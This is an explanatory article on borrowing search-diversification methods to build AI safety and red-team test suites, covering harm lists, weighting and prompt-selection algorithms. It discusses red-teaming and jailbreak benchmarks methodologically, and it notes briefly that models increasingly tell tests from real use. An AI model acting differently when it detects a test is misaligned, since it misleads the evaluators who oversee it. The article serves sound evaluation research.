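# Using search diversification methods to build red-team and safety test suites

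## What safety test suites and diversified search have in common

A safety test suite is a fixed set of prompts that evaluators send to an AI model to measure how often it produces harmful responses. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, and outsiders use them to compare models. Each prompt takes time and money to run and judge, so a suite usually has hundreds or a few thousand prompts, while the harms it tests for range from help with fraud to leaked medical records. The people who build a suite choose its prompts from a larger collection, the candidate pool, and can easily end up with many that test much the same thing.

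Search engine designers face a similar space limit, because a results page has about ten places and a query may have several meanings. Since the late 1990s, information retrieval researchers have developed methods, called search result diversification, for filling those places with relevant results that do not repeat one another. Much of this work also applies to test suites, but some does not, and those exceptions affect what a safety score means.

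### How a suite arrives at a failure rate

The evaluator sends a prompt, records the response and passes it to a judge, which marks it as harmful or not. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule or another AI model. The failure rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the number of harmful responses divided by the number of prompts. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026), a system that generates fresh safety tests on demand, uses a language model to judge responses to harmful requests. For privacy tests, it uses a plain text match, which counts a failure when the response repeats the protected personal data word for word.

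Every prompt counts equally in this average, so what the failure rate measures depends on the mix of prompts in the suite. In a suite with 90 prompts about fraud and 10 about self-harm, a model that refuses every fraud prompt but responds harmfully to all ten self-harm prompts has a failure rate of 10%, the same as a model that fails only on ten fraud prompts. Repetition also distorts the rate, because if twenty of the fraud prompts reword a single request, one weakness can count twenty times.

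Averages of this kind have misled people in practice. Deniz and colleagues examined a leaderboard whose safety score combined nine tests. Seven measured whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two measured whether its output contains harmful language. The rank correlation between the leaderboard and the models' results on newly generated harmful requests was −0.016, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Using only the seven refusal tests raised the correlation to 0.670.

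A fixed benchmark is a test suite that everyone runs unchanged, which makes scores comparable. HarmBench, a well-known example, is a set of 400 harmful requests. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page lists results for 81 models and marks the benchmark as saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes models well. However, the listed results do not follow the original procedure. The original evaluation wraps the requests in 16 attack methods and uses its own judge, whereas the listed results come from sending each request directly and using a different judge. The two procedures therefore measure different failure rates, even though they use the same requests.

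In a red-team exercise, people or programs try to make a particular model fail, adjusting each attempt based on the last response. The failures they find help developers fix the model. But the share of attempts that succeed is a poor way to compare models, because it depends on who was trying and for how long. Prompts from these exercises can also be reused in benchmarks. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team* page describes 995 prompts that evaluators took from human red-team conversations and now reuse as a static set. The attackers wrote these prompts against other models, and nobody adapts them to the model under test.

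Most safety benchmarks are fixed sets. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 170 test known risks defined in advance. Another 33 search for new instances of risks that researchers anticipate but do not fully understand. Diversification methods mostly help with choosing a fixed set. They can spread a suite evenly over what the candidate pool contains, but they cannot add a harm that the pool lacks.

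### Why search engines diversify

The traditional rule for ordering search results, the probability ranking principle, is to estimate how likely each document is to be relevant to the searcher and list the documents from most to least likely. In their survey *Search Result Diversification*, Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2015) trace the rule's optimality to two assumptions: the engine knows each probability with certainty, and the relevance of one document does not depend on the others in the list. Ambiguous queries undermine the first assumption, and repetitive documents undermine the second. The survey cites several estimates that about 16% of web queries are ambiguous and that many more leave part of the searcher's purpose unspecified.

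"Trojan horse" is a standard example of an ambiguous query. It may mean malicious software, the wooden horse of Greek legend or something more obscure. Suppose 60% of searchers want the software, 30% the legend and 10% a hotel of that name. Ten good pages about the software give searchers an average of six useful results, but 40% of searchers get none. Replacing two of those pages with one good page on the legend and one on the hotel lowers the average to 5.2, but every searcher gets at least one useful result. The probability ranking principle maximises the average number of relevant results, so it keeps the ten software pages.

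The same rule also ranks near-copies together. The engine scores each document in isolation, so two documents with almost the same words receive almost the same score, and if one ranks near the top, the other does too. Yet the copy may add nothing for the reader. *Beyond Independent Relevance* (Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty, 2003) makes the general point that a document's usefulness depends on which documents the user has already seen.

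*Less is More* (Chen and Karger, 2006) tested an alternative. Its program picks the first result in the usual way, then picks each later one on the assumption that all the earlier ones were irrelevant. In a search for "Trojan horse", if the software pages already picked were irrelevant, a page about the Greek legend is a better choice than another software page. When the program reranked Google's top 1,000 results for that query, its first ten covered five meanings, compared with three for a conventional relevance ranking and two for Google's own order.

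On 249 test queries from a public retrieval competition, Chen and Karger's method raised the share of queries with at least one relevant result in the first ten from 79.1% to 83.5%, but lowered the average share of relevant results in the first ten from 33.3% to 26.9%. They regard this loss as harmless because they aimed to give each searcher one relevant result. It is less clear whether the loss is harmless for someone building a test suite.

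### The correspondence

In *Diversifying Search Results*, Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009) formulated the search problem in the way that best fits safety testing. They list the possible intents behind a query, assign a probability to each, and estimate how well each document serves each intent. These elements correspond to parts of a safety test suite as follows.

| Diversified search | Safety test suite | Example for a public chatbot |
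|---|---|---|
| Query | Purpose of the evaluation | Finding out whether the model helps people do harm |
| Document | Test prompt | One request in fixed wording |
| Intent | Harm type | Fraud, or self-harm |
| Intent probability | Harm weight | The share of importance that fraud receives |

In search, relevance means how well a document serves an intent. Its counterpart in a test suite is how well a prompt tests the harm it is meant to test. A vague prompt that a model could answer harmlessly has low relevance, even if its subject is unusual.

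The two senses of "diversity" in search also apply to safety test suites. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes variety across the possible meanings of a query from the avoidance of repeats within a single meaning. In a test suite, coverage is the share of listed harm types that the suite tests, and redundancy is repetition within a type. A suite can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a suite that tests all fifty listed harm types, but uses twenty rewordings of one request for each, has full coverage and very high redundancy.

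Agrawal and colleagues also argue against dividing places in proportion to demand, and their argument applies to test suites with little change. If 60% of searchers mean the technological sense of a word, a proportional scheme gives that sense six of ten places. But an excellent first result already satisfies most of those searchers, so the next five add little. Likewise, a harm type that supplies most of the candidate pool should not automatically get most of the places in the suite.

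Harm weights are harder to obtain than intent probabilities. Agrawal and colleagues assume that a search company has usage statistics on what people mean by a query, but no log records how much a type of harm should matter. Someone has to choose the weights and give reasons that other people can inspect.

### Where the correspondence breaks

A searcher may need only one good result, but measuring a failure rate takes many prompts. With a single prompt for self-harm, the measured failure rate for that type can only be 0% or 100%, so a method that treats a harm type as finished after one strong prompt will stop too early. In Chen and Karger's experiments, changing the target from at least one relevant result in ten to all ten raised the share of queries with ten relevant results from 2.0% to 8.4%, but lowered the share with at least one from 79.1% to 67.1%. A test suite needs a target between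 these two, with several prompts for each harm type and more where the evaluator wants a more precise failure rate. Search methods can be adjusted to do this, but evaluators should check the usual settings before adopting them.

Order matters in search because people stop reading. In a test suite, the evaluator runs every prompt and averages the results, so the order of the prompts doesn't affect the score. Many search measures reward a system for placing varied results early, which is mostly irrelevant to a suite. But if the selection method adds prompts one at a time, an evaluator who can run only 200 can use the first 200 it added.

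The most consequential difference concerns rare cases. Agrawal and colleagues set out to satisfy the average user, and they say their method may leave out some intents altogether. Suppose one intent has a probability of 1%. A perfect page for it raises the chance of satisfying the average user by one percentage point. Suppose another intent has a probability of 60%, the pages already chosen fail a tenth of the users who have it, and one more page would satisfy half of those. That page adds three points (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03), so the method chooses it instead. This is sensible for a search engine, but it would be a bad mistake for a safety suite if the 1% stood for requests that are rare but could lead to deaths.

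The remedy is to weight harms by severity as well as frequency. Existing benchmarks offer little guidance on severity. Of the 210 that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. About 79% rely mainly or only on pass-fail proportions, so a rude remark may count the same as dangerous medical advice.

Finally, a prompt's value depends on the model under test, whereas a page about Greek legend stays on topic whichever search engine finds it. A prompt that every current model refuses can't distinguish between them, although it may have distinguished well between last year's models. The *SSPBench Safety* page, which documents the safety suite that the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI) builds with the SSP-Bench method, describes a filter against prompts that all models on a panel trivially refuse or all trivially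 answer. Models may also have seen public prompts during training. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), models now more often distinguish a test from real use, which weakens any prompt that looks like a test.

Choosing prompts on which models disagree is a reasonable way to rank models but a questionable way to judge whether any of them is safe. A prompt that draws a harmful response from every model doesn't help rank them, yet it is the most alarming prompt in the pool. Selecting difficult prompts also raises the measured failure rate. Deniz and colleagues found that five widely used models refused less than 70% of the generated safety prompts, despite scoring about 93% or more on the static leaderboard. Some of that drop probably reflects real weaknesses that the older tests missed, but some must come from the selection procedure, which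 favours prompts on which models fail.

### How far the borrowing has gone

xQuAD and α-nDCG, two tools from search diversification, would be natural candidates for selecting a safety suite's prompts and scoring the suite, respectively. xQuAD favours documents that serve intents the list has not yet served, and α-nDCG gives less credit each time a list returns to the same intent. Eight searches of the preprint literature and the wider web on 6 December 2026 found no public safety suite that used either method this way. Companies may use such methods privately, and somebody may have published the same idea under another name. Searches that combine terms from both fields mostly return work on a different subject, the safety of AI agents that search the web, such as *SafeSearch* (2025).

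The search measures have spread to related problems. *Diversed Model Discovery via Structured Table Discovery* (2026) discusses α-nDCG and similar scores in connection with finding suitable AI models. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) applies coverage to systems that retrieve documents and write answers from them. *Coresets Before Score Sets* (2026) uses facility location for general benchmarks, a rule that favours subsets that contain a close match for every item in the full collection.

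Red-teaming researchers have measured diversity for years, but with different measures from those used in search. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) uses Self-BLEU, which measures how much the wording of generated prompts overlaps, along with other statistics on word sequences. *MTSA* (2025) combines Self-BLEU with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts lie close together. None of these measures uses a list of harm types, so a thousand differently worded prompts about fraud could score well on wording and still leave every other harm untested.

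Some builders of safety suites have arrived at selection methods much like those used in search. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) includes a procedure that goes through a list of harmful goals, taking one prompt for each, until the suite is full. SSP-Bench removes near-duplicates, defined as prompts with an embedding similarity above 0.95, and then adds prompts one by one while keeping a minimum distance between them. Deniz and colleagues credit the approach to psychometrics rather than search. Test designers in that field have long assembled exams from banks of questions.

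*Automated Safety Benchmarking* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes VLSafetyBencher, the closest match the searches found, which was built for models that take images as well as text. It starts from a pool of about 300,000 images and assembles a suite of 4,000 image-question pairs. At each step it adds the candidate with the best score, weighted 50% on disagreement between models, 30% on harmfulness and 20% on diversity. The diversity part rewards distance from the nearest pair already in the suite and an even spread over harm categories. This selection rule is similar in form to maximal marginal relevance, a search method from 1998 that balances relevance against similarity to earlier results.

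The results from Zhu and colleagues are good evidence that selection helps in general, but weak evidence that the diversity part does. When they removed the selection step, the gap in failure rate between the safest and least safe models shrank from about 70 percentage points to 40, but their diversity measure only fell from 83.10 to 82.76. They also report that raising the weight on diversity had little effect. The pool may already have been varied enough, or the measure may be too coarse to register the change. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

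## Listing the harm types and weighting them

A method that selects prompts by harm type takes the list of types and their weights as given and cannot check either. If the list omits a harm, a prompt gets no credit for testing it, so the method passes over such prompts even when the candidate pool has many. A weight close to zero has almost the same effect.

Search experiments give some idea of how much a poor list hurts results. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, introduced xQuAD and tested it on 50 queries with several lists of intents, scoring the first ten results with α-nDCG. Starting from a standard relevance ranking that scored 0.186, xQuAD reached 0.227 with the official list of subtopics. With six lists from three commercial search engines, it scored between 0.158 and 0.186, never beating the original ranking.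 The search-engine lists were more useful when the starting ranking was weaker, at 0.096. All six improved on that score, and four beat the official list.

The official list had an unfair advantage because α-nDCG measured the results against the same subtopics. A test suite has this advantage whenever its builders use one list of harm types both to select the tests and to score their coverage. Coverage can then reach 100% no matter which harm types the list leaves out.

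Automated judges often have their own harm lists, which may not match the suite's. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared automated judges with one person's labels on 1,040 responses. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which has no category for misinformation, missed 35 of the 48 responses that the person had marked as successful attacks, and 23 of those 35 answered misinformation requests. A suite can therefore list a harm type, test it with good prompts and still record hardly any failures because its judge has no category for that harm.

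### Where lists come from

Search researchers have taken their lists of intents from category trees, query reformulations and logs. Agrawal and colleagues sorted queries and documents into an existing subject tree, like the one that the Open Directory Project, a web catalogue, made freely available. Santos and colleagues used reformulations, which are the related searches an engine shows beside its results and the suggestions that drop down from the search box. These gave between 7 and 16 intents per query on average.

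*Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track* (Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff) describes how a public retrieval competition built a list of query subtopics from search logs. Software grouped related queries, partly by whether people clicked on the same pages, and staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned the groups into three to eight subtopics per query. For the query "the current", they reduced eight groups to four subtopics: a radio programme, two newspapers and a magazine. The staff avoided strange and unusual meanings where they could, and the organisers call the result "representative, not exhaustive". That is reasonable for a search competition, but a harm list compiled in the same way would lose its rare types first, including severe ones.

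A model provider's usage policy is the nearest thing to a ready-made category tree for harms. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) studied five popular benchmarks that all took their harm categories from such policies. Policies are public and easy to cite, but they list what providers forbid, so they omit harms from permitted uses. Incident reports can reveal harms that no policy anticipated, but only after someone has suffered one and reported it. User traffic is the closest match to a search log and would supply the frequencies of harms as well as their types. However, outsiders rarely see it, and privacy rules limit what providers can do with it.

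Expert elicitation is slower. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes ten weeks of work on one list of harm types. The team interviewed 12 civil-society experts, reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and at least 10 sets of industry community guidelines, and refined the definitions by writing prompts for them.

Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only 4 propose their own taxonomy of harms, while 53 reuse an existing one and 19 use none. If a popular taxonomy leaves out a type of harm, many later studies will leave it out too.

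### The AILuminate hazard list

MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks, built AILuminate for general-purpose chatbots. Version 1.0 lists 12 hazards in three groups (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*).

| Group | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Nonviolent crimes; intellectual property; defamation; hate; privacy |
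| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice |

Contextual hazards are harmful in some applications and harmless in others, so a tester may exclude them from the test. The definitions apply to responses, not prompts. A response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it. For child sexual exploitation, describing the abuse is also a violation. Defamation requires a statement that is verifiably false and likely to injure a living person's reputation.

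Specialised advice has the oddest definition, because financial, medical, legal or electoral advice passes if it comes with a disclaimer, and judges ignore whether it is correct. For example, a wrong dose with a warning would pass. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark does not test for inaccurate medical advice.

The official test set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each hazard. Half represent naive users, who ask for harmful material directly, and half represent users who know a little about AI safety and put their requests in a misleading context. The overall grade pools all the responses, so each hazard has a weight of one twelfth.

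Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the standard. The list of harm types omits bias, which a working group is studying. No prompts represent expert attackers. The standard follows US cultural norms and was developed without a public comment period.

Harm type is only one of the things that can vary in a test suite, so the prompts have to be divided among many combinations. Crossing the 12 hazards with the two kinds of user splits 12,000 prompts into 24 cells of 500 each. MLCommons has planned for four languages (English, French, Chinese and Hindi), which makes 96 cells. Adding expert attackers as a third kind of user makes 144, and testing each of these in three settings (a single exchange, a long conversation, and text with an image) makes 432. A suite of 12,000 prompts then has about 28 per cell, and a suite of 1,000 has two or three. Keeping 500 per cell would take 216,000 prompts.

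MLCommons has not filled this grid. It says its draft benchmark for attacks on safeguards covers text and text with images, but only in English. A suite needs fewer prompts if it covers only pairs, matching each hazard with each language (48 pairs), each kind of user (36) and each setting (36). That makes 120 requirements, and each prompt counts towards three of them. Such a suite could reveal that a model handles self-harm badly in Hindi, but it could miss a failure that appears only when an expert attacker holds a long conversation in Hindi.

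### Four ways to set the weights

Evaluators can weight harm types by how often people request them, by how severe they are, by the harm they can be expected to cause, or equally. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) models the expected yearly harm from one route of misuse as

expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds and h is the harm per success. The formula needs one change before it can supply harm weights. P includes the chance that the model responds harmfully, which is the very thing a test suite measures, so using P in the weight would count the model's failures twice. The weight should include only the chance that a harmful response leads to real harm.

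Suppose that of every 10,000 harmful requests, 9,000 concern fraud, 900 self-harm and 100 biological weapons. Suppose also that a harmful response leads to real harm 10% of the time for fraud, 5% for self-harm and 1% for weapons. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a medical benchmark, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. If we treat fraud as mild, self-harm as moderate and weapons as severe, expected harm is 900 for fraud (9,000 × 0.10 × 1), 360 for self-harm (900 × 0.05 × 8) and 24 for weapons (100 × 0.01 × 24).

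Suppose Model A responds harmfully to 2% of fraud prompts, 2% of self-harm prompts and 20% of weapons prompts, while Model B's rates are 10%, 5% and 0%.

| Weighting | Fraud | Self-harm | Weapons | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% | 9.5% |
| Severity | 3.0% | 24.2% | 72.7% | 15.1% | 1.5% |
| Expected harm | 70.1% | 28.0% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 8.4% |
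| Expected harm, with weapons severity at 10,000 | 8.0% | 3.2% | 88.8% | 18.0% | 1.0% |
| Equal | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 8.0% | 5.0% |

Model A looks safer by frequency and by the first version of expected harm, and Model B looks safer by the other three weightings. Expected harm is the most defensible weighting in principle, but it depends heavily on a severity figure that nobody can measure well. The ratio of 24 comes from medical consultations and is far too low for a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Even for medical consultations, the researchers chose the multipliers because they kept the ranking of models stable, and a stable ranking is not evidence of how bad the harms are.

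*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) uses a four-level scale instead of multipliers. A grading model rates each response on severity and likelihood combined. A response rates "high" if the worst case is severe, or if a moderate or severe harm is likely. The first condition prevents averaging from hiding rare catastrophes. The drawback is that evaluators cannot add up the levels without assigning them numbers, which reintroduces multipliers.

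Equal weights need no estimates of frequency or severity. Search research offers only weak support for them. Santos and colleagues compared equal weights with weights estimated in two ways from the number of pages matching each intent, and equal weights did best on two of the three starting rankings. They did not find this surprising, because their measures also count all subtopics equally.

Weighting each harm type by its share of the candidate pool would be the safety equivalent of counting matching pages. For *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) adapted the AILuminate list and used a language model to write harmful questions that Wikipedia articles could answer. The full set of 987 questions has 304 on explosives and 8 on biological weapons, because Wikipedia had far more usable material on explosives. Weighting by share in that set would give explosives 38 times the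 weight of biological weapons.

The weights used to choose prompts can differ from those used to combine scores. In the example, weighting prompts by expected harm gives weapons 1.9% of the suite, or about six prompts out of 300, which is too few to measure a failure rate reliably. The evaluator can instead choose 100 prompts for each type and apply the weights to the three failure rates afterwards. Publishing the separate rates also lets readers who disagree with the weights apply their own.

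### Splitting and merging types

Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because a harm's total weight depends on how finely it is divided. Suppose the evaluator in the example splits fraud into phishing, investment scams and identity theft, and each model fails on all three at its old rate for fraud. Each of the five types now has a weight of 20%, so fraud has 60% in total and weapons 20%. Model A's failure rate falls from 8.0% to 5.6%, and Model B's rises from 5.0% to 7.0%. This reverses the ranking, although neither the models nor anyone's view of which harms matter has changed.

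In the AILuminate list, nonviolent crimes is a single hazard, but its definition has six parts: personal, financial, property, drug, weapons and cyber crimes. If each part became its own hazard, the list would have 17 entries. With every entry weighted equally, the combined weight of nonviolent crimes would rise from 8% to 35%, and the weight of indiscriminate weapons would fall from 8% to 6%.

The balanced version of RAG-Safety-Bench, for example, has 346 questions, with at most 20 per subcategory. The nonviolent crimes category has five subcategories, so it has 96 questions, or 28% of the suite. The sex-related crimes category has two subcategories and 28 questions, or 8%.

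Merging harm types shifts weight in the same way. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) groups AILuminate's 12 hazards into seven categories so that each category has enough examples to train a classifier. That is a sensible reason to merge hazards, but it is unrelated to how important they are. If a test suite weighted the seven categories equally, a hazard with its own category would count for 14% of the total, and one that shared its category equally with another would count for 7%.

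The simplest protection is to set weights for a few broad groups and divide each group's weight equally among the harm types in it. Splitting fraud into three then gives each part a third of fraud's weight and leaves all other weights unchanged. The choice of broad groups still matters, but there are few enough for people to debate properly.

### Adding types that developers omit

All the lists described so far are top-down, meaning that somebody defines the categories first and the prompts follow. *The Responsible Foundation Model Development Cheatsheet* (2024), a review of tools for developers, found that this was true of the safety taxonomies it covered. It suggests instead that red-teamers could create their own categories, which researchers would then standardise. But red-teamers work from instructions, and whoever writes those has usually decided what to look for.

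Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, measured how much red-teaming instructions matter. They first reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found that the instructions varied along 13 dimensions. Some asked people to make the AI behave badly in any way, while others named a single risk area and its subcategories.

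They then ran a simulation with AI attackers, using five real sets of instructions from Anthropic, Meta, the university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. They rewrote each set to cover physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy separately, each at three levels of detail, which gave 45 versions. One attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version and sent them to five target models. Of the resulting 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable data. Another model judged the responses.

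Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of a harmful response by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. Increases of that size would raise the overall success rate from about 17% to roughly 20% and 21%, respectively. More detail lowered the success rate for physical harm from 14.6% to 12.5% and for autonomy harm from 19.2% to 15.3%. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% at the middle level of detail, then rose to 22.7%. The success rate was 21.7% for instructions with worked examples and 14.4% for those without. It was 15.1% for instructions that defined the harm and 18.7% for those that did not.

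The figures for examples and definitions are weaker evidence because Feffer and colleagues did not vary these features independently. The features came with the five original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets could explain the differences.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the designers of an exercise largely choose which risks it covers, rather than discover them. This is plausible, but the simulation supports it only indirectly. Every version specified the harm to look for, and the researchers counted successful attacks, not which harms attackers would have chosen themselves. The attackers were also language models, and people may respond to instructions differently. A direct test would give human red-teamers open or narrow instructions and compare the kinds of harm they report.

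Public red teaming can bring in people who do not share the developer's assumptions. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025), in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, argue that in-house teams favour their company's harm categories over those users might name, and are often not diverse enough. They also consider the popular risk lists too general for most real settings, because norms differ between places.

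The first of three exercises in late 2024 enrolled 457 people from across the United States to test a meal planner for harmful food advice, a travel adviser for factual errors and a film guide for spoilers. For the second, the organisers picked people from the 30 top scorers to test office software at a security conference, using six categories from a NIST risk list. They also asked these testers to assess the list itself. The third exercise tested for cultural bias in nine Asia-Pacific countries and languages.

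These exercises show that public red teaming is practical, but they don't show that it adds harm types. Kennedy and colleagues don't report how many harms were missing from the existing lists, and in the first two exercises the organisers had set the scenarios or categories beforehand. In a related project for AILuminate, the Indian organisation Tattle Civic Tech worked with social workers, psychologists and journalists to write 2,000 prompts in Hindi, but all of them covered two hazards already on the list. Organisers who want to extend a list should let participants describe harms in their own words before seeing it, then publish the reports that fit no existing type. Those reports can also help estimate how many types remain unlisted.

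### What a fixed list makes comparable

Adding harm types can make results harder to compare. If every developer uses its own list, or changes it each year, nobody can tell whether a lower failure rate comes from a safer model or an easier list. The stated reason for basing the seven-category classifier on AILuminate is that results from ad hoc categories can't be compared across systems or cited. A shared list also makes it harder for a developer to drop the harms on which its model does badly.

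Two suites that both list "privacy" may still measure quite different things. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran 13 open models on the prompts of all five of their benchmarks and scored every response with all five scoring procedures. They checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models similarly for the same harm. The rankings agreed fairly well for concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate. Agreement between two benchmarks on the same harm exceeded agreement across different harms within a single benchmark in only four of ten categories. Thirteen models is a small sample, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this part of their analysis exploratory.

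Scores are therefore comparable only if the prompts and the judge stay fixed along with the list of harm types, which makes the list even harder to change. Evaluators can get most of the benefits of both a fixed list and an updated one by freezing a numbered version of the core suite and reporting new harm types separately. When they move a new type into the core, they can rerun older models on the new version to keep scores comparable.

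## Choosing prompts that differ from one another

Selecting prompts by harm type requires labels, but a large candidate pool may have none or mix labels from several lists that do not match. Builders can still avoid repetition by using one of several selection methods that need only a relevance score for each prompt and a similarity score for each pair of prompts. The similarity score usually comes from embeddings. The standard measure, cosine similarity, is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

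### Maximal marginal relevance

Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed maximal marginal relevance (MMR) as a way to stop search results and automatic summaries from repeating themselves. MMR builds a list one item at a time. At each step it gives every remaining candidate the score

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × (highest similarity to any item already chosen)

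and adds the candidate with the highest score. The user sets λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the result is an ordinary relevance ranking, and at λ = 0 relevance has no effect after the first pick.

Suppose prompt A asks for help with a phishing email and has a relevance of 0.90. Prompt B rewords A, with a relevance of 0.88 and a similarity to A of 0.95. Prompt C is a vaguer request about identity theft, with a relevance of 0.60 and a similarity to A of 0.20. The suite is empty at first, so MMR starts with the most relevant prompt, A. The scores for the next place are:

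| Candidate | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| B | 0.5 × 0.88 − 0.5 × 0.95 = −0.035 | 0.9 × 0.88 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.697 |
| C | 0.5 × 0.60 − 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.200 | 0.9 × 0.60 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.520 |

With λ = 0.5 MMR picks C, and with λ = 0.9 it picks the near-duplicate B. The choice switches at a λ of about 0.73. (A later section counts pairs like A and B in public benchmarks.)

Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to survey a topic, then raising it to about 0.7 to focus on the most important part. Those values do not transfer to other systems, because the effect of λ depends on how widely the relevance and similarity scores are spread. If a different embedding model gave A and C a similarity of 0.70 instead of 0.20, λ = 0.5 would select B (−0.035) over C (−0.050). Anyone who changes the embedding model therefore has to tune λ again.

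The original evidence for MMR in search was thin. In a pilot with five undergraduates, four chose MMR over a standard relevance ranking for a search task. The students preferred MMR for exploring a subject and the relevance ranking for looking at closely related documents.

### Methods that consider the whole pool

MMR compares a candidate only with the prompts already chosen, so it makes no difference whether the candidate resembles 500 others in the pool or none. Facility location does take the rest of the pool into account. The name comes from the problem of placing warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. For a suite S, the method calculates

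f(S) = Σ (over every prompt i in the pool) of max (over every prompt j in S) of similarity(i, j).

The formula adds up each pool prompt's similarity to its nearest chosen prompt. Finding the suite with the highest total is impractical for a large pool, so programs use a greedy procedure that repeatedly adds the prompt that raises the total most.

*Submodular Evaluation Subset Selection in Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Nian, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proves that the total is submodular, which means that a prompt never adds more to a suite after other prompts have been added than it would have before. A new prompt raises the total only where it is closer to some pool prompt than anything already chosen, and a larger suite leaves less room for such improvements. Because of this property, if similarities are never negative, the greedy total is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible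 total for a suite of k prompts. Each greedy step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total, so after k steps at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the gap is left, which is always below 37%.

The guarantee applies to the similarity total, not the accuracy of a failure rate, and it can be almost meaningless. Nian and colleagues rescale cosine similarity to run from 0 to 1, so a cosine of 0.4 becomes 0.7. If every pair in a pool scored at least 0.7, a suite of any single prompt would already reach 70% of the best total.

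*Coresets Before Score Sets* describes a related problem that arose when the calculation used all similarities between prompts. The first few picks captured nearly all of the attainable total, which left little to separate later candidates. The remedy was to keep each prompt's similarities to its closest neighbours and set the rest to zero. The number of neighbours needs tuning because if there are too few, every candidate adds about the same amount and the order becomes arbitrary.

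Farthest-point selection, also called k-center, aims instead to leave no pool prompt far from the suite. It repeatedly adds the prompt whose nearest chosen prompt is farthest away. MMR with λ = 0 does the same if distance means 1 minus similarity. With straight-line distances, the farthest pool prompt is at most twice as far from the suite as the best possible for a suite of that size.

A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns a probability to every possible subset, with higher probabilities for subsets whose members differ more. A standard DPP draws subsets of varying size, as *Incremental Column Subset Selection via Conditional Determinantal Point Processes* (2026) explains, so a builder who needs a fixed number of prompts would use the fixed-size version, a k-DPP. The probability of a subset is proportional to the determinant of the table of similarities between its members. For two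 prompts with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Prompts A and B have similarity 0.95, which gives 0.0975, while A and C have similarity 0.2, which gives 0.96, so the k-DPP is about ten times as likely to choose A and C.

*Not Worth Another Token* (Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues, 2026) adds relevance to a DPP by multiplying each similarity by the relevance of both items. This favours B, the more relevant prompt, and reduces the advantage of A and C to a factor of about 4.6.

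The determinant also penalises a prompt that blends several chosen ones, even if it doesn't closely match any of them. But if the table contains plain cosine similarities between embeddings of 384 numbers each, any subset of more than 384 prompts has a determinant of zero, so the method can't tell suites above that size apart.

### A small remote cluster

The methods differ most on a rare harm that is unlike everything else in the pool. Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts has 980 about fraud, 10 about biological weapons and 10 junk items, such as garbled text from a scraping error. The suite contains one fraud prompt so far. The fraud and weapons prompts have a relevance of 0.9, and the junk items 0.1. Fraud prompts have a similarity of 0.8 to the one already chosen, and weapons prompts have a similarity of 0.2 to it. The weapons prompts have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, and each junk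 item has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else.

For facility location, suppose a second fraud prompt is slightly closer than the first to 300 others, raising each one's similarity from 0.80 to 0.83. It adds 9 to the total for those prompts and 0.2 for itself, which makes 9.2. A weapons prompt adds 0.8 for itself and 0.6 for each of the other nine weapons prompts, which makes 6.2. A junk item adds only 0.9, all of it for itself.

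| Method | Fraud prompt | Weapons prompt | Junk item | Next pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility location (amount added) | 9.2 | 6.2 | 0.9 | Fraud |
| Farthest-point (distance) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Junk |
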